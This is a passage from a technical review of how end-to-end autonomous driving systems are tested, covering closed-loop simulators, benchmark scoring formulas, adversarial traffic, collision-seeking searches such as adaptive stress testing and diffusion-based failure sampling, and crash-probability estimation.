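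Reconstructed images are most accurate along the recorded route. Farther from it, the renderer has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, so image errors grow when the car is off course and needs to recover. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes AlpaSim's default protocol, which limits this problem by ending the evaluation as soon as the car collides, leaves the road, or deviates too far from the recorded route.

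Generative video models create images from a layout of lanes and objects, so they can show scenes that nobody filmed. These models can be very slow. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 GPU-hours to generate 5.4 seconds of video from six cameras. Geng and colleagues use a faster generator, which takes about 1.5 seconds per item, and run the planner only twice a second.

The generated images also make objects harder to detect. Geng and colleagues ran UniAD on real nuScenes images and on generated versions of the same scenes. Its mean average precision for detecting objects fell from 37.93% on the real images to 18.46% on the generated ones, and was lower still on images from two older generators. Geng and colleagues describe the gap as minimal on most perception measures, which is fair for finding the drivable area, where the score fell from 69.15% to 63.07%, but not for finding vehicles.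 Some collisions in a simulator like this may be caused by the images rather than the driving.

### Moving the other road users

The easiest way to simulate the surrounding traffic is to replay its recorded motion. This is realistic as long as the ego vehicle behaves like the recorded driver. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier, the car behind keeps to its recording and drives into it. AlpaSim corrects for this by counting only front and side impacts as at-fault collisions. Like the fault rules discussed earlier, this one doesn't assign fault to the ego vehicle when its needless braking causes a real rear-end crash.

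In rule-based traffic, each simulated driver follows the lane, keeps a safe gap and reacts by braking when the space ahead shrinks. This takes little computing, but the drivers are too orderly. They don't look at their phones or misjudge a gap, so the simulation contains too few of the errors that the ego vehicle should be able to handle.

Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers and can reproduce more of their variety. They need large datasets and more computing, and they are open to the same drift as any other imitation model, so a simulated driver may wander off the road for no human reason. Geng and colleagues use a model that predicts 32 possible paths for a nearby vehicle, each with a probability. To make the traffic hostile, they run the scene once, record the ego vehicle's path, and then choose a likely and smooth path that hits it early. This takes two runs per test, and the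 attacker can't adapt if the ego vehicle drives differently the second time. (Later sections cover the search for dangerous scenarios and the traffic models used to estimate probabilities.)

### How the benchmarks score a drive

Bench2Drive runs standard routes in CARLA with traffic and staged hazards. Its driving score is

$$\text{DS} = R \prod_i p_i$$

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed and each *p*ᵢ is a penalty for one collision or traffic violation. On CARLA's usual settings, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Comfort is outside this score.

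NAVSIM asks for a single four-second plan from recorded sensor data, then simulates the car following it. The planner never sees the new position, so the test is not fully closed-loop. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

where NC is the no-collision score, DAC says whether the car stayed on the drivable area, EP is progress, TTC is a time-to-collision check and C is comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1. An at-fault collision with a moving road user makes NC zero, and with it the whole score. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that the second version, NAVSIM-v2, multiplies a score from real positions by one from artificially shifted positions, which tests some ability to recover.

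NeuroNCAP sets up three kinds of encounter, with a stationary vehicle, an oncoming one, or one approaching from the side. It gives 5 points for avoiding the collision. Otherwise, the score depends on the impact speed:

$$4\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_{\text{hit}}}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where *v*₍ref₎ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Progress and comfort don't count, so a car that stopped at every shadow could get full marks.

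The AlpaSim challenge scores each scene by multiplying three numbers, for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress. It does not score comfort. HUGSIM multiplies route completion by an average of safety and comfort scores over the drive. Teams build for the score, so what it leaves out can affect how their systems drive. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their challenge planner may run a red light because its training labels did not include traffic lights.

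Results from the same simulator may not be comparable either. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* uses 913 AlpaSim scenes with one rollout each. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) uses 60, so one more collision raises its collision rate by 1.7 percentage points.

### How a combined score hides collisions

Suppose system A completes all of its 100 CARLA routes but hits a vehicle on ten of them. System B never hits anything but stops early and completes 90% of each route. Each of A's routes with a collision scores 60 instead of 100, so its average score is (90 × 100 + 10 × 60)/100 = 96, which is higher than B's 90 despite the collisions.

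Under the AlpaSim rule, a route with a collision scores zero. A system that collides on one route in ten and completes the others therefore scores 90, the same as a system that never collides but completes only 90% of each route. By the cost figures given earlier, though, a serious collision is far worse than a passenger having to walk the last few streets.

NeuroNCAP's scale can similarly make a system look better than it is. SparseDrive collided in 28% of runs but still averaged 4.0 out of 5. The collision-free runs contributed 3.6 points, and the runs with collisions added 0.4 because the car had slowed a little before impact.

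Sural and Rajkumar found that DiffusionDrive scored zero on 653 of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, despite averaging 88.1. Their modified version, DriveSafer, raised the average to 90.3 and cut the zeros to 340. Most of this reduction came from keeping the car on the road, which DriveSafer did partly by using a map. Failures to stay on the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while all other zeros fell only from 205 to 186. The no-collision score barely rose, from 98.2 to 98.3, so the drop in zeros does not reflect a large fall in collisions.

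*Lao Siji* (2026) reports results for its 433 AlpaSim scenes in a better format. Along with the mean score, it gives the number of scenes that scored zero and how many of those involved an at-fault collision or leaving the road as the cause. To apply the collision costs, a tester also needs to know the impact speed and who was hit.

### Hidden pedestrians, work zones and hostile drivers

The combined scores understate how much collisions matter in these tests. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) found that collisions made up most of the violations by TransFuser++, a leading CARLA model, on the simulator's official routes. Many of its time-outs also resulted from an earlier collision. But only 55 of the 1,521 collision clips they collected on those routes involved a pedestrian, so such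 routes provide little evidence about pedestrian collisions.

Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, built 100 CARLA scenarios around common hazards and tested two models with high Bench2Drive scores. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras. LEAD's driving score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95, and SimLingo's from 85.07 to 41.00. The share of routes with at least one collision was:

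| Scenario type | Routes | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work zones | 75 | 36% | 45% |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden pedestrians and workers | 15 | 60% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 43% | 45% |

LEAD has the lower overall collision rate only because three quarters of the routes are work zones. If the three route types counted equally, its rate would be 55% and SimLingo's 45%. The pedestrian groups are small, and neither weighting reflects how often these hazards occur on real roads. The study's success rates need careful interpretation, because in both pedestrian groups the success and collision rates add up to more than 100%.

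Sahu and colleagues propose a stricter score with extra penalties, for example for a collision without braking beforehand. LEAD scores 11.85 on it and SimLingo 15.27. These scores are very low mostly because of poor comfort. The safety penalties alone lower LEAD's score from 39.95 to 36.88, and multiplying by its comfort score of 0.321 accounts for the rest of the drop.

The averages don't show how individual collisions happen. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD brakes on and off and hits the child at 13 mph, 1.2 seconds after the child becomes visible. SimLingo hits the child at 22 mph, after 0.65 seconds. On the injury curve described earlier, the risk of severe injury is under 10% at LEAD's speed and close to 25% at SimLingo's. SimLingo had approached too fast to have much chance of stopping. From the same distance at 22 mph, a car that braked firmly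 after a quarter-second delay would still have hit the child at about 15 mph.

Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on 500 traffic segments, with and without a hostile vehicle. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, hostile | VAD, ordinary | VAD, hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Segments completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |
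| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

In hostile traffic, UniAD keeps the higher driving score, although VAD is slightly better at avoiding collisions and completes more segments. Both models' scores fall sharply, and poor images alone can't explain the drop because the ordinary runs used the same image generator. Poor images may still have contributed, since a weak detector matters more when a car cuts in. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable, because the rule for choosing the attacker's path doesn't account for whether the ego vehicle could escape. Seyam and colleagues, by contrast, rejected 15% of their attacks because the ego vehicle could not escape.

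### Collisions caused by perception or by planning

Seyam and colleagues checked whether DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before each NeuroNCAP collision. They counted the vehicle as detected if the model found it in at least half of the frames in which it was 5 to 35 metres away. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. Raising the required share of frames from 30% to 70% lowered DiffusionDrive's figure only from 97.8% to 89.3%.

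DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle but still hit it in 6.8% of runs when that vehicle was stationary, 52.5% when it was oncoming, and 50.0% when it approached from the side.

This rule counts a vehicle as detected too easily. A vehicle found in half the frames may have been missed in the ones that mattered. The model could also have misjudged its speed or direction, as Uber's system did in Tempe, and the failure would still be classified as a planning error.

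Further training gives stronger evidence, because Seyam and colleagues adjusted only the planning part and left the perception networks unchanged. For each planner, they generated 50 scenes in which another vehicle exploits that planner's weaknesses, and paired each scene with a safe escape path for the planner to learn. The table compares NeuroNCAP collision rates after training on these scenes with the rates after training on 50 scenes of other kinds.

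| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a shifted position | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses in the style of Challenger | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Improving the planner without changing perception prevented about half the collisions. Collision rates on ordinary nuScenes recordings hardly changed, at 0.088% for SparseDrive and 0.071% for DiffusionDrive. The training scenes also had to suit the planner. DiffusionDrive still collided in 30.8% of runs after training on the attacks aimed at SparseDrive.

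Most of the improvement came from side encounters, but against oncoming vehicles, SparseDrive scored better after training on the scripted or Challenger-style scenes. DiffusionDrive's 19.2% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

An older comparison points the same way. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, cite NeuroNCAP's published results for UniAD and for a simple rule that brakes whenever UniAD detects something in a corridor ahead. With stationary vehicles, the rule collided in 9.6% of runs and UniAD's own planner in 87.8%, using the same perception. (In the other encounters, the rule always collided.)

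Xiong and colleagues also found that perception failures played a larger part in ordinary traffic. Across UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, 10.6% to 20.7% of open-loop collisions on nuScenes involved an object that the planner had not detected. They counted a collision whenever a plan came within a metre of any labelled road user, including people and vehicles that were small or half hidden. Each NeuroNCAP run, by contrast, centres on one threatening vehicle, usually in plain view. The 4.1% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to road users who are hard to see, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

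The same work introduces RiskMonitor, a small network that uses a planner's internal outputs to predict whether its plan will end in a collision. If the predicted risk is high, the car brakes to a halt. On NeuroNCAP, this cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple check for overlap between UniAD's plan and its own predictions of other vehicles' paths cut the rate to 33.3%, so UniAD already contained much of the necessary information.

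NeuroNCAP overstates how well such a monitor would work on the road, because every scenario is dangerous and needless braking isn't penalized. On ordinary nuScenes drives, with one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor caught only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan led to a collision. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a version without explicit positions and paths also caught a smaller share of collisions with undetected objects than with detected ones. A monitor that relies on the planner's perception misses some of the same objects the planner does.

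### Testing the simulator

Repeat runs are the easiest check. Timing differences, random traffic or a planner that samples its paths at random can turn a near miss into a collision. The tester runs each scenario several times with identical settings, then with different random seeds, and records how often the outcome changes. If *n* independent runs give a collision rate *p*, its standard error is

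$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Xiong and colleagues repeated NeuroNCAP's official UniAD test, running each of 20 scenarios 50 times, and got a collision rate of 63.9%, compared with 68.7% in the original study. For 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, or 2.1 for the difference between two such tests. Chance would not usually produce a gap of 4.8 points, so the set-ups probably differed. A new model that beats a published score by five points on this benchmark may therefore not be better, and the tester should rerun the older model on the same installation.

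Running each scenario more times doesn't make up for having few scenes. NeuroNCAP's 20 scenarios come from only 14 nuScenes scenes. When Xiong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenes, RiskMonitor ranked dangerous moments better than the overlap check by 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 14.4, which includes zero.

To test the simulator's images, the tester recreates a recorded drive in simulation along exactly the same path, runs the system on both the real and simulated versions, and compares the detections, the plans and the moment braking starts. Geng and colleagues compared detections this way and found that the score halved. Differences in the plans matter more, because a planner may tolerate some lost detections and react badly to others. If a system's plans differ more between the real and simulated versions than two competing systems' plans differ from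 each other, the simulator can't reliably rank those systems. This comparison also doesn't test views from off the recorded path. Testing those requires a second real recording from a different position.

Researchers can also check a result by testing with a different renderer from the one used in training. Seyam and colleagues trained on generated video and tested on neural reconstructions, so their improvement was not an artefact of one kind of image. However, they used only one closed-loop simulator.

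Track tests also check the simulator's physics. Engineers stage a scenario with a dummy pedestrian, measure the speeds and timing, and run the same scenario in simulation. They repeat both enough times to compare the average and spread of when the car detects the dummy, when it brakes, where it stops and how fast it is going if it hits. Even a small error in the vehicle model can matter. In the van scene, if the simulated brakes took hold 0.15 seconds too early, the simulation would show an impact at 7 mph instead of 12 mph.

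Researchers have published much less evidence of this kind than image comparisons, and none of the closed-loop collision rates in this section has matched track results. The closest evidence is from the Volkswagen tests described earlier, in which artificial and real raindrops gave opposite results.

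## Searching for scenarios that end in a collision

Designers chose most of the scenarios in the closed-loop tests above in advance, so those tests mainly reveal failures the designers thought of. In a search, an algorithm chooses the scenarios. It runs a rollout, records how close the car came to a collision, changes the traffic or the sensor errors, and tries again. It can't try every scenario, since even one other car with five possible actions at each of 40 steps could follow about 10²⁸ different sequences.

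### Three different tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, separate three tasks that people often confuse. In falsification, the tester looks for any disturbance that makes the system break a requirement, which shows whether it can fail. (A disturbance is anything the search controls, such as a pedestrian's movements or an error in a sensor reading.) Most-likely-failure analysis shows how the system would most plausibly fail. Probability estimation shows how often it will fail. In the notation used earlier, with *p*₀ for the density of the base distribution, the three results are

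$$\text{any } x \text{ with } f(x) \le \gamma, \qquad \underset{x:\, f(x) \le \gamma}{\arg\max}\; p_0(x), \qquad P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

The answers differ in the van scene. Suppose the distance between the car and a person stepping out follows a bell curve with an average of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 4 metres (both invented). At 17 mph, with firm braking and a half-second delay, the car needs 7.9 metres to stop, so it hits anyone who steps out closer than that.

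Falsification might return a pedestrian at 3 metres, whom the car hits at full speed before the brakes take hold. This result is far from typical, because only about 1 in 100,000 pedestrians would appear that close. The most likely failure is a pedestrian just under 7.9 metres away, whom the car barely touches. This result is also misleading, because it is the mildest failure and adds almost nothing to the expected collision cost. The probability of failure is the area of the bell curve below 7.9 metres, or about 1 in 800.

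Optimisation can handle the first two tasks. Corso and colleagues describe a cost that the search tries to make as low as possible:

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x) > \gamma \\ -p_0(x) & \text{if } f(x) \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

The search looks for scenarios with lower safety scores until it finds a failure, then looks for more probable failures. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a single score, the safety score minus a multiple of the probability, may be easier to optimise in practice, but the tester then has to choose the multiple.

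### Where the methods came from

Falsification developed largely in control theory. Engineers write a requirement in temporal logic and try to lower its numerical margin, described earlier. Some use route-finding algorithms from robotics to build up a disturbance step by step and steer the simulation into situations it has not yet reached. In one such search, described by the Stanford AI Lab, complicated movements of the car ahead made an adaptive cruise control system fail. Ordinary sampling would rarely have produced those movements.

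Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. It originated in work on aircraft collision avoidance, in which the researchers could not see the simulator's internal state and controlled only the seed of its random number generator. A car company can use the same setup to have outsiders test its software without revealing how the software works.

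Software engineers contributed evolutionary search, which keeps the most dangerous scenarios from each round, combines them and makes small random changes. They usually run it on open-source driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo or Autoware. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports detecting 34 bugs by running such a search for a week. Each run took 150 seconds on average, so one machine could manage about 4,000 a week. The simulator accounted for 94% of that time. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) points out that random changes often produce scenarios that make no sense, which the simulator rejects only after using up computing time.

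Metamorphic testing, also from software engineering, helps when nobody can say exactly what the car should do. The tester instead states how two related runs should compare. For example, moving a parked car further from the road should not cause a collision. If it does, at least one of the runs exposed a fault.

### An evolutionary search on Apollo

Most evolutionary searches favour scenarios that bring vehicles close together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that this keeps leading the search back to the same near miss. They therefore search first for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other.

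Each scenario in the system lists, for every second, the speed of each other vehicle and whether it goes straight or changes lane to the left or right. A genetic algorithm swaps vehicles between scenarios, changes their speeds, and favours the scenarios with the most conflicts. After five rounds, a second search takes the scenario with the most conflicts and changes the other vehicles' speeds just before each conflict to try to turn that conflict into a collision.

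Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two other vehicles in the LGSVL simulator. Each method had 1,600 search steps, and they ran each test three times. The averages were:

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conflict search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |

AV-Fuzzer found nearly as many collisions as the new method but fewer than half as many types. When Chen and colleagues removed the conflict stage from their method, it found 197 collisions of 7 types. When they also replaced the targeted speed changes with random ones, it found 123 collisions of 4 types.

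The advantage over MOSAT is less certain, because the three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types of collision and people sorted the collisions by eye. The results are also weak evidence about current driving systems, because *ICSFuzz* (2024) had described LGSVL, and the test tools built on it, as outdated two years earlier.

### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

AST treats the simulation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent is the adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the driving system is part of the world the adversary acts on. Because the adversary sets everything that would otherwise be random, the same actions always produce the same rollout.

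*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a car travelling at 25 mph towards a pedestrian crossing. In two versions of the scenario, one pedestrian walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second, starting either 2 or 4 metres from the middle of the lane. A third version adds a second pedestrian coming from the other side. The car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic, modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

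At each step, the adversary chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and four set the errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. Under the disturbance model, each number has a bell curve centred on zero, so the most likely pedestrian walks steadily and the most likely sensor reading is exact. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\ln(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

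where *d* is the final distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian. *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the six numbers together lie from their expected values, in standard deviations.

A step without disturbance carries no penalty, and one with *M* = 2 carries a penalty of 1.1. A hundred such steps add up to 110, while finishing 2 metres from the pedestrian without hitting her carries a penalty of 12,000. The adversary therefore learns to cause a collision first. The distance term helps by penalising a near miss less than a wide one. The adversary then learns less improbable ways to cause the collision.

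The standard AST reward adds up the log-probabilities of the disturbances. If the disturbances are independent, this sum is the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely sequence has the highest total. The term that Koren and colleagues use only approximates the log-probability, and it can rank sequences in the wrong order. Ten steps with *M* = 1 receive a total penalty of 6.9, while a single step with *M* = 10 receives 2.4. Yet under their bell curves, the ten small disturbances are more than 10¹⁹ times as probable as the single large one.

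The study used two solvers, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible choices and spends more time on the branches that have earned higher rewards. It can work with random seeds alone. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose each disturbance from the current positions and speeds, so it needs access to the simulator's state. For both solvers, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

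| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian starts at 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| Pedestrian starts at 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The table exaggerates the difference in speed because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average length of a tree-search run by 100, the number of repeats they considered necessary. A single run from 4 metres took about 18,500 steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning needed. However, reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search did in every scenario, even when the researchers ignored the small sensor errors that tree search never quite eliminated.

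Only the second of the three collisions gave the designer something to correct. In that scenario, the pedestrian keeps walking, and the car does not respond to her until she is in the road, when it is too late to stop. This failure needs almost no disturbance, and the obvious fix is for the car to track people at the kerb. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the other two collisions. In the first, for example, she turns towards the car as she crosses. They suggest counting only the collisions for which the car is responsible, but that again requires defining fault, which is difficult.

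### Sampling many kinds of failure

An optimiser tends to find one failure and return it over and over, which researchers call mode collapse. If a car can hit a pedestrian either by braking late or by swerving the wrong way, the tester wants to know about both. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to draw failures in proportion to how often they would occur:

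$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) \propto \begin{cases} p_0(x) & \text{if } f(x) \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in small steps. In DiFS, each sample is a whole sequence of disturbances, and the network takes the desired safety score as an input.

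DiFS begins by simulating ordinary disturbances drawn from the base distribution and training the network on them and their scores. It then sets a threshold, for example at the median score, and uses the network to generate disturbances aimed at scoring between the threshold and failure. After simulating these, it lowers the threshold to the new batch's median and trains the network again on the more dangerous samples collected so far. If the score is the closest approach to another vehicle, the median might fall from 12 metres to 7 and then to 3. The process stops when the threshold reaches the score for a collision.

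Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five simulated problems, including a car at an intersection, a lunar lander and an F-16 recovering from a dive. For each problem, they first collected 1,000 true failures by plain sampling, which took 2 billion simulations for the lander. They then measured coverage, the share of those true failures that had a generated failure nearby. On the lander, DiFS covered 88% and AST 3%. On the F-16, DiFS covered 98% and AST 0.2%.

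DiFS also had the best coverage at the intersection, but Delecki and colleagues found no sign of more than one kind of failure there, so the driving test gives little evidence that DiFS finds different kinds of crash. The method also had a budget of 100,000 simulations for the intersection, which would take about 174 days on one machine at the 150 seconds per run that *DriveFuzz* reports.

### A commercial truck

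Most of these searches used driving systems much simpler than commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reported the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial trucking system. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, supported the study and employs three of its authors.

In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The search adds an error to the vehicle's perceived position at every step. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations in metres of

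$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

where *x* is the distance to the vehicle along the road and *y* the distance across it. At 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres.

Warner and colleagues first ran 2,000 simulations with errors drawn at random from these curves. The truck never collided, whereas the basic Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of its runs. They then trained AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each and tested both on 300 more.

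| Method | Test runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% (nine collisions) | −1,491 |

AST found far more collisions, but they required much less likely errors. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS failures as about as likely as the random runs. A particular sequence of errors that causes a crash can be as likely as any other ordinary sequence, but there could be so few of these sequences that none appeared in the 2,000 random runs, which had no collisions.

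Warner and colleagues did not measure these errors on a real sensor. They treat the curves as an upper limit set by a safety specification, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That argument has a gap. Adding up the log-probabilities step by step treats successive errors as independent, but a badly aligned sensor can be wrong in the same direction for minutes. Small errors that persist could be more dangerous than larger ones that cancel out. (A later section covers errors measured from real perception systems.)

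To see what the failures had in common, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to 300 AST failures. Each failure is a list of position errors, one pair per step. PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences between the lists. They grouped the patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". The largest errors came just before the collision, so engineers know which moments to examine. Replaying the eigenfailures caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

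Warner and colleagues also conclude that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, because errors along the road varied more between failures. This is doubtful, because PCA measures how much the errors vary, not whether they cause collisions. The errors across the road followed nearly the same pattern every time, and Warner and colleagues themselves say that a leftward error is necessary for a collision. Replaying each failure with one of the two kinds of error removed would show which matters more. The results may also reflect how AST searches as much as the truck's weaknesses, since all 300 failures came from this method, which is prone to mode collapse.

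### Unrealistic traffic

A search keeps any behavior that is rewarded, even if no real driver would act that way. The probability term in adaptive stress testing (AST) discourages this but doesn't prevent it, because the penalty for failing to cause a collision is much larger than the penalty for using an improbable disturbance. Testers should therefore check the probability of each failure afterwards and set aside those below a stated limit.

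Rules about the other vehicle's behaviour filter collisions more directly. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) discards a collision if the other vehicle earlier cut in or braked inside a safe gap, or accelerated into the back of the ego vehicle. Its rules are written in temporal logic and based on highway scenarios from the international standard ISO 34502. When both cars are in the same lane, the safe gap is a simpler version of the responsibility-sensitive one described earlier. It assumes that both cars brake equally hard and that the rear car reacts in 0.2 seconds, and it adds a 5-metre margin.

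If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), this gives a safe gap of only 10 metres. A car could cut in with a gap of less than half a second, and the resulting collision would still count as valid. With a reaction time of one second, the safe gap would be 30 metres. The share of failures that pass the filter therefore depends heavily on the reaction time the tester chose.

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two learned controllers in a simple two-dimensional simulator, with 4,000 runs for each method. An adversary rewarded for every collision found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm whose cars could not react. Rewarding the adversary only for valid collisions fixed this. Their full method used 3,000 runs to train an adversary with this reward, then 1,000 to vary the starting positions and speeds while replaying the adversary's actions. It found 60% to 70% more valid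 failures than the same adversary alone.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Even in realistic traffic, a collision can be unavoidable. Warner and colleagues calculate the deceleration needed to avoid each collision, and they call the collision unavoidable if that exceeds 7 metres per second squared. By this measure, four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable.

But the result depends on when the required braking is measured. In the earlier example of a detector that missed a stopped car, the required braking rose from 2.9 to 7.1 metres per second squared as the gap shrank from 20 metres to 10. A measurement at 10 metres would make that collision look unavoidable, although the car could have braked during the previous second. In the trucking study, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5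 seconds about two seconds earlier. Some of the four collisions may therefore have been avoidable. It is better to measure the required braking when the other vehicle starts its manoeuvre, or to replay the scenario with a competent reference driver.

Searches also waste runs on scenarios that are too easy. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls a test irrelevant if the ego vehicle, without changing speed, would pass the point of conflict before the other vehicle arrived. It also identifies a most critical case, and a system that passes this case should in theory pass all the easier ones. But a neural network may still fail an easier case, so the tester has to sample those too.

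### Near-duplicates and simulator faults

Hundreds of failures may be instances of only a few problems. AV-Fuzzer's 302 collisions, for example, were of five types. Humeniuk and colleagues remove near-copies by comparing the two cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact. They then describe each remaining failure as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and count the events they would have to add, remove or change to turn one sequence into another. Grouping similar sequences reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 patterns.

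Twelve videos are few enough for an engineer to watch, and these showed clear weaknesses, such as changing lane into a car alongside. But the number of patterns depends on the settings and on which events the researchers chose to record. Two collisions with the same events but different causes inside the software would be grouped together.

Some apparent failures come from faults in the simulator. *ICSFuzz* searches for bugs in the collision detector of the CARLA simulator, which can hide a real failure if the detector misses a contact or create a false one if it reports a contact too early. Two vehicles may overlap at the start of a scenario, or the simulated physics may let a car change direction instantly. An optimiser is especially likely to find such faults because exploiting them is an easy way to earn a high reward.

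The tester can recalculate each contact from the logged positions and outlines of the vehicles, and reject any simulated run with impossible acceleration. Rerunning the failure in a second simulator is a stronger check. If the collision disappears there, the tester has to find out which simulator is wrong before counting the failure against the driving system.

### Why the share of crashes in a search is not a crash rate

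In the Apollo test, 310 of 1,600 steps (19%) ended in a collision, but this figure doesn't measure how often Apollo would crash in traffic, because it depends on the search method. When random changes replaced the full method, the same software on the same road collided in 8% of steps. The trucking study shows this dependence even more clearly. While tuning AST, Warner and colleagues changed settings such as its learning rate and batch size, and the share of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3% to 100%, even though the truck, the scenario and the error model stayed the same.

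A search deliberately draws scenarios from a distribution, *Q*, that makes failure more likely. The share of those scenarios that end in a crash, *Q*(*f*(*X*) ≤ *γ*), therefore differs from the true crash rate, *P*₀(*f*(*X*) ≤ *γ*). Delecki and colleagues measured both for the lunar lander, which failed about 0.00006% of the time under plain sampling. After training, 67% of DiFS samples and 91% of AST samples ended in failure, more than a million times the true rate.

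Weighting each sample can correct for the difference, as the next section explains, but only if the tester can calculate how likely the search was to draw that sample. A genetic algorithm usually doesn't allow this calculation, so engineers can use the collisions it finds to decide what to fix, but not to estimate the probability of a collision.

The same problem affects comparisons between software versions. If a search finds 300 collisions in the old version and 150 in the new one, the new version may be safer, or its failures may be harder for that search to find. Replaying the 300 saved scenarios shows whether the update fixed those failures, but not whether it introduced others. If a search finds no failures, how confident a tester can be that the system is safe is an open question, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

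## Estimating the probability of a collision

A company deciding whether to run its cars needs to know how often they would crash in ordinary traffic. The quantity to estimate is *p* = *P*₀(*f*(*X*) ≤ *γ*), the probability under the base distribution that a rollout's safety score is at or below the danger threshold. If each rollout covers 2 kilometres, a *p* of 0.00002 means one dangerous event every 100,000 kilometres (about 62,000 miles) on average.

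This is a rate over all the traffic in the base distribution. Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, instead train a network to estimate the chance that a given situation leads to a collision within the next few seconds. That estimate could serve as a warning in a moving car, but it does not show how often such situations arise.

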